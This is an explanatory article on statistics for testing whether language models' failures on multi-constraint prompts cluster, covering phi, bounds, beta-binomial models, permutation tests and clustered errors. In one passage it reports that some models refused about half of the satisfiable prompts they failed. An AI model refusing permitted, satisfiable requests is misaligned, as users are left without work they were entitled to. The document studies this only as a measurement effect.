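# Whether language models' failures on multi-constraint prompts are correlated or independent

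## What does it mean for constraint failures to be independent?

A prompt to a language model often sets several requirements at once, such as a word limit, a required keyword and a file format. A response that misses just one of them may be useless. How often a model meets every requirement depends on how often it misses each one and on whether the misses occur in the same responses. Suppose a model meets each of ten requirements 90% of the time. It meets all ten in about 35% of its responses if the misses are independent, and in 90% if they always occur together.

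Take this prompt, which sets four requirements:

> Describe a folding bicycle for an online shop. Answer with at most 60 words. Include the keyword "commute". Wrap the entire output in JSON format. Use lowercase letters only.

JSON is a text format, built from names and values inside brackets, that other programs can read. Six invented responses might fare as follows.

| Response | At most 60 words | "commute" | JSON | Lowercase | All four |
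|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| 3 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 4 | fail | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| 5 | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| 6 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Share passed | 5/6 | 5/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 3/6 |

Response 2 opens with "Here is your description:", which breaks both the JSON rule and the lowercase rule. Response 4 runs too long and hits the output limit before its closing bracket. Multiplying the four pass rates gives 5/6 × 5/6 × 4/6 × 5/6, or 39%, while the model met all four requirements in 50% of its responses. With six responses, that gap is less than one response, too small to mean anything. Over 600 responses, the same gap would be far too large to attribute to chance.

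The four rates alone do not determine the last column. If the same five misses fell in five different responses, one of the six responses would pass. If the misses on length, keyword and case all fell in the two responses that broke the JSON rule, four would pass.

Two requirements fail independently when missing one doesn't change the chance of missing the other. In the table, the model broke the lowercase rule in one of six responses overall, but in one of the two that broke the JSON rule and none of the four that followed it. With more than two requirements, independence has to hold for every combination, not only for each pair.

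### Terms, and the names that papers use for them

A *constraint* is one checkable requirement in a prompt, and *k* is the number of constraints that a prompt sets together, so k is 4 in the bicycle example. A *verifier* is the program or model that decides whether a response meets a constraint. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, a benchmark of conversations that carry several constraints, write each verifier's verdict as 1 or 0 and multiply the k verdicts for a response. The result is 1 only if every verdict is 1. The *joint success rate* is the average of that result over all responses:

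joint success rate = average of (v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ)

The multiplication here is only a compact way of writing "and", and it holds however the failures fall. The *product prediction* multiplies averages instead:

product prediction = (average of v₁) × (average of v₂) × … × (average of vₖ)

Under independence the two agree, apart from chance variation in a finite sample. Without independence they usually differ.

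A product prediction can also use either of two averages. The *isolated rate* is how often a model meets a constraint when the prompt sets no others. The *in-company rate* is how often the model meets it when the prompt also sets others. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) calculated a separate product prediction from each rate in *When Instructions Multiply*.

This kind of measurement goes back to IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of "verifiable instructions", such as a minimum number of sentences, a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. A short program checks each type. To build the prompts, the researchers attached one to three randomly chosen instructions to a base request. Random instructions can conflict, as when one requires five paragraphs and another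 fewer than 20 words, so the researchers removed illogical combinations with the help of a language model. They then had a model rephrase the remaining prompts and edited the results by hand.

The programs apply a strict criterion and a loose one. Under the loose criterion, a response also passes if it would pass with its first line, its last line or its markdown font marks removed. The choice of criterion can change how much failures cluster. In the bicycle example, response 2 has two failures under the strict criterion, but removing its first line fixes both, so neither counts under the loose one.

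Zhou and colleagues reported two rates for each criterion, the share of single instructions followed and the share of prompts with every instruction followed (77% for GPT-4 in November 2023, on the strict criterion). Later papers use the same two rates under different names. Harada and colleagues equate IFEval's rates with the soft and hard satisfaction rates of FollowBench, a 2024 benchmark that adds constraints to a request one at a time. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, calls them marginal and strict constraint satisfaction rate (CSR). The labels in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) are easy to misread, because "ins" there refers to the rate for whole prompts, whereas "instruction-level" in IFEval refers to the rate for single constraints.

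| Source | Share of single constraints met | Joint success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues; Harada and colleagues | instruction-level accuracy | prompt-level accuracy |
| FollowBench | soft satisfaction rate | hard satisfaction rate |
| Vasileva | marginal CSR | strict CSR |
| Xu and colleagues | constraint-level pass rate | task-level pass rate |
| *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* | Acc_con | Acc_ins |

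The middle column is an average over many constraints. A benchmark that publishes only this average does not provide the separate rates that must be multiplied to make a prediction for a particular prompt. The two columns are equal when a prompt has one constraint (k = 1) and can differ when it has more.

### Interference and correlation

A model may meet a constraint less often because the prompt also contains other constraints. This is *interference*, and it can be detected by comparing how often the model meets the constraint alone with how often it meets it alongside others. Harada and colleagues found a severe case in Python programs with up to six style rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length in 99% of programs when that was the only rule, but in only 20% when there were five other rules. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate fell from 97% to 2%.

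Those numbers do not reveal whether the programs with overlong lines were also the ones that broke the other rules. That is a question about *correlation*: given the in-company rates, do failures fall in the same responses more often than chance would put them there? Either effect can occur without the other. Suppose that a model meets a word limit 90% of the time when it stands alone, and a keyword rule 90% of the time when it stands alone. A prompt then sets both, and 100 responses come out like this:

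| | Keyword met | Keyword missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit met | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Word limit missed | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The constraints interfere heavily here, since the success rate for each drops from 90% when it is given alone to 60% when both are given together. The failures are still independent, because the model included the keyword in 60% of the responses that kept to the limit (36 of 60) and in 60% of those that did not (24 of 40). Multiplying the two 60% rates gives 36%, exactly the joint success rate, whereas multiplying the two 90% rates gives 81%.

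Now suppose that the 100 responses come out like this instead:

| | Keyword met | Keyword missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit met | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Word limit missed | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The success rates for the word limit and the keyword both stay at 90% when the constraints are combined, so there is no interference. The failures are strongly correlated, because the model missed the keyword in 8 of the 10 responses that broke the word limit but in only 2 of the other 90. The model met both constraints in 88% of responses, above the 81% predicted by multiplying the two success rates, whether they are measured on separate prompts or on the combined prompt.

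Interference lowers the joint success rate, while positive correlation raises it above the product of the in-company rates, so the two effects can cancel out. If each in-company rate fell to 84% and the model still met both constraints in 81 of 100 responses, the joint rate would equal the product of the isolated rates. An analyst who multiplied only the isolated rates would wrongly conclude that the constraints neither interfere nor fail together.

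ComplexIF comes close to a real example of correlation without interference. Xu and colleagues tested 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6 27B, on conversations with one to three format constraints. As the number of constraints (k) rose, the share of individual constraints met stayed between 33% and 40%. The rate of meeting all constraints together fell from 33% at k = 1 to 12.5% at k = 3. For every model, this joint rate was higher than the product of the individual rates, by an average of about 3 percentage points at k = 2 and 6 points at k = 3.

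The evidence for correlation is stronger than the evidence against interference. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model met all its constraints in at least one of eight attempts, and a task with three constraints has more ways to fail that filter. The remaining three-constraint tasks may therefore have easier constraints than the single-constraint tasks, so a flat rate could hide some interference. A cleaner test would use the same request and constraint twice, once alone and once with other constraints added.

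*VCIFBench* (2026), a benchmark for prompts about videos, similarly separates constraints that are hard in themselves from those that become fragile when combined with others. It then examines whether some pairs fail together more often than their individual failure rates predict.

### Where failures may cluster

Failures can bunch by constraint type, by prompt, or by the state of the model during one response.

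Some types of constraint fail together because their verifiers depend on the same property of the response, a *shared output feature*. Suppose a prompt asks for exactly five sentences whose first letters spell DREAM. A sixth sentence breaks both rules, although neither rule made the other harder to follow. Vasileva, who tested 15 models from Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-5.5, attributes most of the correlation she found to such overlaps. Constraints that only a human or a model can judge may also overlap in meaning. For example, "clear purpose" and "use unambiguous language" may be one requirement worded twice. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that the correlation between compliance with these two constraints was 0.575 in Mixtral and 0.866 in DeepSeek-R1, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

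Differences in difficulty between prompts can also make failures correlated, even when the constraints have nothing in common. For example, half the prompts in a test might be easy, with each of two constraints met 95% of the time, and half hard, with each met 55% of the time. Over the whole test, each constraint is met 75% of the time, so multiplying the rates predicts that the model will meet both in 56% of responses. If failures are independent within each half, it actually meets both in 60%, the average of 90% for the easy half and 30% for the hard half. Xu and colleagues explain their own result this way, suggesting that some tasks make all their constraints harder to meet.

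A language model generates each piece of a response based on the text before it, so what it writes early on affects everything that follows. A refusal, an empty answer or an answer cut off at the output limit is a *common cause*, one event that makes several constraints fail together. Models differ greatly in how often this happens. In Vasileva's tests, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts that they failed, while the Llama models, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused fewer than 1% of theirs. But a common cause doesn't necessarily break every constraint. A one-line refusal to describe the bicycle would lack the JSON and probably the keyword, but it would still be under 60 words.

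Giving a model the same prompt many times helps separate the effect of the prompt from that of the state. A hard prompt should cause trouble on most attempts, whereas an intermittent refusal should affect only some. Vasileva distinguishes independence across constraints within one response, discussed above, from independence across repeated attempts at one prompt. She gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt met every constraint. If the attempts had been independent, the joint success rate would have risen by 51 to 54 percentage points at its peak. It rose by 22 to 24, because the models tended to repeat the same failure.

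Yet Vasileva found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent within single responses. The two findings are compatible if a model tends to fail the same constraint each time it answers a given prompt. A model might break the lowercase rule in every description of the bicycle because the brand name it chooses has a capital letter, and miss the word limit in only some of them, for unrelated reasons. Five attempts would then help very little, but multiplying the success rates for each constraint, measured with the others present, would still correctly predict how often a response to that prompt meets them all.

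## How does correlation change the chance of meeting every constraint?

For two constraints, the *phi coefficient* accounts for the whole gap between the joint success rate and the product prediction. Phi is the ordinary correlation between two pass/fail outcomes, and it lies between −1 and +1. It is zero if the failures are independent, and positive if the constraints pass or fail together more often than they would by chance. In-company rates already include any interference, so when the product prediction uses them, any gap beyond sampling noise comes from correlation.

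### Two constraints

Call the constraints A and B, the rates at which a model meets them pA and pB, and the verifiers' verdicts vA and vB, each 1 or 0. The covariance of the two verdicts is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

covariance = average of (vA × vB) − pA × pB

The average of vA × vB is the joint success rate, so the covariance is exactly the gap. Phi is the same covariance divided by the standard deviations of the two verdicts. A verdict that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), and undoing the division gives

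P(A and B) = pA·pB + phi·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

Suppose a model keeps to a word limit in 80% of its responses and includes a required keyword in 80%, with a phi of 0.5. The product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The square root is √(0.16 × 0.16) = 0.16, and half of that is 0.08. The model therefore meets both constraints in 72% of its responses, against 64% under independence. Per 100 responses:

| | Both met | Only word limit met | Only keyword met | Neither met |
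|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi = 0 | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| phi = 0.5 | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

Both rows contain 40 failures. Correlation cannot change that total, because the expected number of failures per response is always the sum of the separate failure rates, here 0.2 + 0.2. But it does change how many responses contain a failure. The 40 failures fall in 36 responses when phi is zero and in 28 when phi is 0.5, so more responses meet both constraints when failures are correlated.

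Correlation helps only when the user needs every constraint met. For that user, a response that fails both constraints is no worse than one that fails a single constraint, so the tripling in the last column does no harm. When one success out of two is enough, as with two attempts at the same prompt, the same correlation lowers the chance of at least one success from 96% to 88%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a phi of 0.92 between the failures of two AI agents that both ran Mistral Small 24B, one handing its work to the other. An operator who counted the second agent as an independent safeguard would greatly overestimate the protection it adds.

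Small values of phi are hard to interpret because phi can reach +1 only if the two constraints are met at the same rate. If a model meets one constraint 95% of the time and another 60% of the time, the failures overlap most when every failure on the first is also a failure on the second. The model then meets both constraints 60% of the time, compared with 57% if the failures were independent, and phi is only 0.28. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that, when failure rates differ, phi can even reverse the order of two experimental conditions, making the weaker association appear stronger.

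### How far the joint rate can move

The counting argument extends to any number of constraints. The failures per response, on average, equal the share of responses that fail times the number of failures in each failed response. Rearranged:

joint success rate = 1 − (average failures per response) ÷ (average failures per failed response)

A model that meets each of ten constraints 90% of the time averages one failure per response. If no response had more than one failure, every response would have exactly one, and none would meet all ten constraints. If the constraints always failed together, 10% of responses would contain all the failures, and the other 90% would meet every constraint. If failures were independent, 35% of responses would meet every constraint, and the rest would average about 1.5 failures each.

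Those extremes are the Fréchet bounds, which hold for any pattern of failures:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ joint success rate ≤ the lowest of p₁, p₂, …, pₖ

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that some pattern reaches each bound, so tightening the bounds requires knowing more than the separate rates. For k constraints, the lower bound is zero whenever the average rate is at or below 1 − 1/k. This includes four constraints at 75% and ten at 90%.

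When a model rarely misses any single constraint, the range of possible joint rates narrows, and independence gives a rate near the bottom of that range. If a model meets each of ten constraints 99% of the time, it meets all ten between 90% and 99% of the time, and independence predicts 90.4%. Correlation could therefore raise the joint rate by up to 8.6 points but lower it by less than half a point.

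### The beta-binomial model

A range from 0 to 90% is too wide to be useful for prediction. To get a single number, an analyst has to assume something about how the failures cluster, and the *beta-binomial model* is a common choice. The model first gives each response its own success chance, drawn from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. The response then meets each constraint independently with that chance. Responses with a high chance tend to meet every constraint, so failures cluster in the responses with a low chance.

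In this model the average rate is α/(α + β), the correlation between any two constraints is 1/(α + β + 1), and the joint success rate is

P(all k) = product over j = 0, …, k − 1 of (α + j)/(α + β + j)

Take a rate of 0.9, a correlation of 0.1 and ten constraints. A correlation of 0.1 requires α + β = 9, and a rate of 0.9 then requires α = 8.1 and β = 0.9. The ten factors are

8.1/9 = 0.900, 9.1/10 = 0.910, 10.1/11 = 0.918, … , 17.1/18 = 0.950

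and they multiply to about 0.48, against 0.35 under independence. Each factor has a meaning of its own: it is the chance of meeting the next constraint, given that the response has met the previous j. Under independence it would stay at 90%. Here it climbs to 95%, because a response that has passed nine checks probably drew a high success chance. The failed responses are correspondingly worse, with about 1.9 failures each.

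The same formula gives these joint rates for other values of k and of the correlation, always with each constraint met 90% of the time:

| k | Independent | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.0% | 81.5% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 62.1% | 64.7% | 69.2% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 42.4% | 48.4% | 57.3% |
| 20 | 12.2% | 23.6% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

A correlation of 0.1 adds less than one percentage point to the chance of meeting both constraints in a pair, and a test of two constraints would need several hundred responses to detect it reliably. With ten constraints, the same correlation adds more than 13 points to the chance of meeting them all, and with twenty, it makes that chance 2.7 times the product of the individual rates. The effect grows because every pair contributes in this model, and ten constraints form 45 pairs while twenty form 190. Researchers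 usually call correlations of this size weak, as Vasileva does with the average phi of 0.067 in her tests. That description is fair for a pair, but whether it is fair for a whole prompt depends on the number of constraints and on how the correlation varies across pairs.

The model needs only two numbers, which is why Harada and colleagues could fit a version of it to prompts with up to ten constraints. But it assumes that every constraint has the same average rate and every pair has the same correlation, so it can't represent two constraints that nearly always fail together alongside eight that don't. It also can't describe negative correlation, because the correlation in the model, 1/(α + β + 1), is always above zero.

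### Easy and hard prompts

Differences in prompt difficulty are the most natural explanation for why the chance of success varies between responses. A short calculation gives the correlation these differences produce.

Suppose that on any given prompt a model meets each constraint with the same chance P, independently of the others, and that P differs between prompts. On one prompt the model meets two constraints together with chance P × P. The joint rate over the whole test is therefore the average of P², whereas the product prediction is the square of the average of P. The average of the squares exceeds the square of the average by the variance of P, so

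phi = (variance of P) ÷ (p(1 − p))

where p is the average of P. Any variation at all makes phi positive.

In the earlier test with an easy half (95% for each constraint) and a hard half (55%), P always lies 20 percentage points from its average of 75%, so the variance is 0.2² = 0.04 and phi is 0.04/0.1875, or 0.21. With two constraints, this correlation raised the joint rate only four points above the product prediction. With ten, the product prediction is 0.75¹⁰, or 6%, while the true joint rate is 30%. Almost all of the successes come from the easy half, where the model meets all ten constraints 60% of the time, compared with about one response in 400 in the hard half.

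No constraint influences any other in this example. Meeting the keyword rule is evidence that the prompt was easy, which makes it more likely that the model also kept to the word limit. An analyst who knew which half each prompt came from could multiply the rates within each half and predict the joint rate correctly. The same arithmetic applies to anything else that varies across a test and shifts all the success chances together, such as the model's state from one response to the next, or the model itself if someone pools results from strong and weak models. It is impossible to tell from phi alone which of these factors produced the correlation.

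Research on repeated attempts provides a close parallel. If a model solves a problem with chance p on each try, the chance that k independent tries all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this for Pythia models on each of 128 mathematics problems. But the average chance of total failure across the problems shrank far more slowly, as a power of k, because a few very hard problems stayed unsolved through many attempts and came to account for most of the average. The same calculation applies to the chance that a model meets every constraint, except that the easiest prompts come to account for most of the average. In the beta-binomial table, going from ten constraints to twenty cuts the joint rate to about a third of its value under independence, but only to about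 two thirds at a correlation of 0.1.

A mixture of prompts yields positive correlation only if the same prompts tend to be hard for both constraints. Suppose the model meets the word limit 95% of the time on half the prompts and 55% on the rest, while it meets the keyword rule 55% of the time on the first half and 95% on the rest. Each constraint still averages 75%, but the joint rate on every prompt is 0.95 × 0.55, or 52%, below the 56% expected if the constraints were independent, and phi is −0.21.

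### When meeting one constraint costs another

Negative correlation can also arise between constraints on a single response. A prompt might ask for a product description of at most 60 words that mentions the weight, the price, the folded size and the warranty. Longer descriptions are more likely to include all four details but also more likely to exceed the limit, so responses that satisfy one constraint tend to violate the other.

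If the model again meets each constraint 80% of the time but phi is −0.25, the identity gives a 0.64 − 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.60 chance of meeting both. In 100 responses, the model breaks the word limit in 20 and omits a detail in 20 others. Phi can't be any lower at these rates because no response contains both failures.

When a model meets each of two constraints 90% of the time, phi cannot go below −0.11, so a value near −0.1 looks small but may be close to the strongest trade-off those rates allow. If all 45 pairs among ten such constraints have a phi of −0.11, every response fails exactly one constraint and the joint rate is zero. By comparison, a correlation of +0.1 across all pairs raised the joint rate from 35% to 48% in the beta-binomial model. Vasileva's measurements have not shown widespread trade-offs of this kind. Only one of the 601 pairs of constraints had a negative phi, at −0.055.

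### Why pairwise correlations do not settle the joint rate

With two constraints, the rates and phi together determine the joint rate. With three or more, they leave it open, even when every phi is exactly zero. Consider two patterns of failure for ten constraints at 90%:

- In 1% of responses the model breaks all ten, in 90% it breaks exactly one, and in 9% it breaks none.
- In 45% of responses the model breaks exactly two, in 10% exactly one, and in 45% none.

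In both patterns the failures are spread evenly across the constraints, so each constraint fails in 10% of responses. Any two fail together in 1% of responses, exactly as they would if they were independent. Yet the joint rate is 9% in one pattern and 45% in the other. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) gives formulas which show that these are the lowest and highest joint rates possible for ten constraints that are each met 90% of the time and are independent in every pair. If every larger combination is independent too, the joint rate is 35%.

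Positive correlation leaves a wider gap. Here are four patterns for ten constraints at 90%, in all of which every pair has a phi of +0.1:

| Pattern of failures | Joint success rate |
|---|---|
| 1.9% of responses break all ten constraints, 81% break exactly one | 17% |
| 1.1% of responses break all ten, the rest fail independently | 39% |
| Success chances vary as in the beta-binomial model | 48% |
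| 14.5% of responses break exactly two, 23.7% break exactly three | 62% |

The two middle rows show the cases to expect in practice. A rare shared cause, such as a malfunction that ruins the whole response, creates correlation between every pair of constraints but affects few responses, so it raises the joint rate only four points above the product. Differences in difficulty that produce the same phi raise it by 13 points. Knowing the source of a correlation as well as its size therefore helps predict performance on a ten-constraint prompt.

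An average phi is even less informative. Suppose the ten constraints form five unrelated pairs, and phi is 0.9 within each pair because both verifiers depend on the same output feature. The average over all 45 possible pairs is again 0.1, but the model meets both constraints in a given pair 89% of the time and all ten constraints 56% of the time, well above the beta-binomial figure.

Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the same problem affects anyone who fits a dependence model to pairwise data. In their example, three components each succeed 60% of the time, and every pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. A standard model of correlated failures fits those numbers perfectly and implies that all three succeed together 39% of the time. A different pattern with the same individual and pairwise rates implies 33%. If the second pattern is the real one, collecting more pairwise data only narrows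 the confidence interval around the wrong answer. The remedy is to record the joint outcome, or at least outcomes for groups larger than pairs.

### When the product is a safe minimum

Positive correlation is often taken to mean that the product prediction errs on the cautious side. For two constraints this is correct, because the gap is the covariance. For three, the gap has two parts:

joint rate − product = covariance of v₁ with (v₂ × v₃) + p₁ × covariance of v₂ with v₃

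The last term is a pairwise covariance. The other term relates one constraint to the joint outcome of the remaining two, and it can be negative even if all three pairs are positively correlated. Bhardwaj and colleagues, who derived the general version of this formula, describe the product as "genuinely conservative" for any chain in which every component must succeed. For more than two components, that claim requires a stronger condition than positive correlation between pairs.

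Pass/fail outcomes have *positive orthant dependence* if, for every group of constraints, the model meets the whole group at least as often as the product of its success rates and breaks the whole group at least as often as the product of its failure rates. The first requirement makes the product of success rates a lower bound on the chance of meeting every constraint. *On the association and other forms of positive dependence for Feller processes* (2018), a paper on random processes, places orthant dependence between positive correlation, which is weaker, and *association*, which is stronger. Association requires a covariance of at least zero between any two scores that never fall when an additional constraint passes. *Positive association of the oriented percolation cluster in randomly oriented graphs* (2017) likewise treats positive correlation between pairs as a weak form of dependence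 and association as a much stronger one.

Checking the condition directly would mean measuring every group of constraints, including the full set, and measuring the full set makes a bound unnecessary. But the condition is guaranteed if prompts vary along a single scale of difficulty, every constraint is at least as likely to pass on an easier prompt, and outcomes are independent once the difficulty is fixed. The product of the individual pass rates is then a lower bound for any k. The beta-binomial model meets these requirements, and so does a model in which a common cause makes every constraint fail at once and the remaining failures are independent.

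The 17% pattern in the table fits neither description. All its pairs are positively correlated, but its joint rate is half the product prediction. About 2% of responses fail every constraint, which makes every phi positive, while each of the other 98% fails at most one. Real prompts could produce a similar pattern if satisfying one constraint used up the few words available for the others, and the model occasionally gave an answer that satisfied none of them. Recalculating phi without the responses that fail every constraint would reveal the trade-off, because every pair would then be negatively correlated.

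## How can the product prediction be tested, and what can mislead the test?

A fair test compares the observed joint success rate with the product of in-company rates, taking both from the same model, the same k and the same sets of constraints. If the two sides differ in any of these, a gap can open between them even when failures are independent. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the tasks and keep them fixed, so that the prompts at k = 1 and k = 10 differ only in their constraints.
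2. Use only combinations of constraints that some response could satisfy.
3. Collect the responses and record every verdict, along with its model, prompt and attempt.
4. For each model, calculate how often it met each constraint at each k.
5. For each prompt, multiply the rates of the constraints it sets. Average these products over all the prompts and compare the result with the observed joint rate.

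In the last step, multiplying the rates for each prompt and then averaging the products gives a different result from averaging the rates first. Suppose half the prompts set five constraints that the model meets 95% of the time each, and the other half set five that it meets 55% of the time each. The two products are 77% and 5%, which average 41%. Averaging the rates first gives 75%, and 0.75⁵ is 24%.

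Harada and colleagues come close to this design. They took 216 writing tasks from IFEval and tested each one with k constraints, for every k from 1 to 10, so a difficult topic counts equally at each k. They kept 15 of IFEval's 25 constraint types, dropping those that were hard to combine or that models rarely met even alone. An algorithm then selected only sets of compatible constraints.

When constraints come from a large pool, screening out incompatible combinations changes the mix of constraints as k rises, because constraints that combine easily survive more often. Vasileva drew random combinations from 36 types, and her compatibility checker rejected about 32% of them at k = 4 and 98% at k = 12. A tester can avoid this change in the mix by fixing one compatible set of ten for each task and drawing the smaller sets from it.

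The case k = 1 provides a check on the rates in step 4, because the joint rate and the product are then equal and the gap must be zero. Vasileva reports a gap of 26 points at k = 1. Her 15 models met 71% of single constraints, so the prediction must have been about 44%, close to their 43% average over all values of k. She probably used rates pooled over k. If so, the gaps she reports at small k are too large to read as correlation. Her phi coefficients don't have this problem, because she calculated them at fixed k.

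Step 3 involves an implicit decision about how to count missing responses. Vasileva left out 397 of Claude 4.7 Opus's 4,527 prompts, most of them because a content filter blocked the request. *VCIFBench* counts blocked and empty outputs as failures. This choice can change the result. For example, if ten independent constraints are each met 90% of the time and a filter blocks 8% of the prompts, the joint rate and the product are both 35% when the blocked prompts are excluded. Counting those prompts as failures on every constraint lowers the joint rate to 32% and the product to 15%. Both methods are legitimate but measure different things, so a test should report both results. Verifier faults can create false correlation in a similar way.

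### The permutation test

The observed joint rate will rarely equal the product exactly, so the tester needs to know how large a gap chance alone would produce. One way to estimate this is to remove any correlation from the data and then measure the joint rates.

A permutation test starts with a table of verdicts for one model and one k, with a row for each response and a column for each constraint. Shuffling each column separately preserves every constraint's success rate but leaves only chance to determine which failures share a response. Repeating the shuffle several thousand times and recalculating the joint rate each time shows what rates to expect under independence. If only 1% of the shuffled tables have a joint rate as high as the observed one, independence is a poor explanation. An observed rate below nearly all the shuffled ones points to negative correlation.

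Three of the six bicycle descriptions from the start met all four constraints, a joint rate of 50%, while the product prediction was 39%. The joint rate also averages 39% over all possible shuffles, but it reaches 50% or more in about two shuffles out of five, so the six descriptions are no evidence of correlation. With 600 responses in the same proportions, most shuffles would give a joint rate within about two points of 39%, and the observed 50% would be far outside that range.

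If prompts set different constraints, the table has blanks, and the tester should shuffle each constraint's verdicts only among the prompts that set it. If the model made several attempts at each prompt, the tester can shuffle in two ways. The first is to move all of a prompt's verdicts on one constraint to another prompt as a block, which tests for correlation from any source, including prompt difficulty. The second is to shuffle a constraint's verdicts only among the attempts at a single prompt. This keeps each prompt's difficulty the same, so any remaining gap must come from something that varies between attempts, such as an intermittent refusal.

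The same shuffle can test a single pair of constraints, but this test is much weaker. With 36 types and k = 4, two particular constraints appear together in fewer than one prompt in 100, so 400 prompts would contain about four examples of each pair. Testing hundreds of pairs will also produce some false positives. At the usual 5% threshold, Vasileva's 601 pairs would produce about 30 even if every failure were independent. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes two standard corrections for this problem, the Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg methods.

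### The regression alternative

The permutation test can detect clustering but does not measure how much of it comes from each source. A logistic regression with random effects can. It treats each verdict as one observation and, for a given model, takes the form

log-odds of meeting constraint c = base rate of c at this k + prompt effect + response effect

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 2.2. The prompt effect is one number shared by every verdict on a prompt, and the response effect is one number shared by every verdict on a single response. The regression treats the prompt effects as draws from one bell curve centred on zero and the response effects as draws from another, and it estimates the variance of each curve rather than estimating each effect freely.

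The prompt variance measures how much prompts differ in how hard they make all their constraints. If it is 1, a constraint that the model meets 90% of the time on a typical prompt is met 96% of the time on a prompt one standard deviation easier and 77% of the time on a prompt one standard deviation harder. With ten such constraints, the model meets all ten 35% of the time on the typical prompt, 67% on the easier one and 7% on the harder one. The response variance measures how much attempts at the same prompt differ, as they would if the model sometimes refused. If both variances are zero, the failures are independent given the base rates.

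The regression needs a third term, for each combination of prompt and constraint, when a model repeats the same mistake on every attempt, as with the capitalised brand name in the bicycle descriptions. Without it, the regression may attribute the repeated mistake to the difficulty of the whole prompt.

Separating these terms requires several attempts at each prompt. With only one attempt per prompt, the regression can estimate only the combined size of the prompt and response effects. The regression also assumes that each effect makes all the constraints easier to satisfy or all of them harder, so in this form, like the beta-binomial model, it cannot represent a trade-off between two constraints.

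Vasileva fitted a related statistical model, borrowed from educational testing, that gives each prompt a difficulty and each language model an ability. She fitted it to pass-or-fail results for whole prompts, so it can't show whether constraints fail together within a response. A more flexible version, with an extra number for each prompt, did not converge, which she attributes to having only 15 language models.

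### Why errors must be clustered by prompt

Standard formulas for the margin of error assume independent observations, but ten verdicts on one response are not independent, nor are five attempts at one prompt or ten versions of one task. Harada and colleagues have 2,160 prompts built from only 216 tasks, and if those tasks happen to be too hard, they will be too hard at every k.

Clustered standard errors correct for this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula, which starts with the square of the ordinary standard error and adds a term for every pair of scores in the same group. If scores in a group tend to be high or low together, the added terms are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If all the scores in a group are identical, the group counts as one observation. Miller found that clustered errors were three times the ordinary ones for Anthropic models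 on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

The correction can change a conclusion. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested whether rewriting a list of constraints into a tidier prompt helps models follow it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rewritten prompts lowered the share of constraints met by 1.2 points. A standard test on 1,200 pairs of responses gave a p-value of 0.03. But groups of responses shared the same list and rewritten prompt, and when they resampled whole lists to account for this, the p-value rose to 0.49.

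The same method, usually called a cluster bootstrap, gives a margin of error for the gap between the joint rate and the product. The tester draws whole tasks at random, with replacement, recalculates both the joint rate and the product, and repeats. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because several paraphrases of one question are not independent. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

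Extra attempts at the same prompt therefore help less than extra prompts. In one of Miller's examples, the chances of success on different questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A second attempt at every question cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. In this example, five attempts at each of 140 prompts estimate the average about as precisely as single attempts at 300 prompts, but require 700 responses instead of 300.

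Testers sometimes make the model's output more repeatable instead, by setting its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Vasileva and Anand and Chattaraj both did this in their main experiments. Miller advises against it unless the tester is interested in that particular setting. At temperature zero, a model that would otherwise answer a true/false question correctly 60% of the time always gets it right, and one that would answer correctly 40% of the time always gets it wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions. A test at temperature zero could therefore show a different amount of clustering from what users see at ordinary settings.

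### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose the product prediction is 0.35 and the true joint rate is 0.40. For a test with a 5% false-positive rate to detect the difference 80% of the time, it needs

n = (1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.40 × 0.60))² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 725

or roughly 700 prompts with one response each. The 216 prompts that Harada and colleagues have at each k can reliably detect a gap of about nine points in a single model, so a smaller gap could easily go unnoticed.

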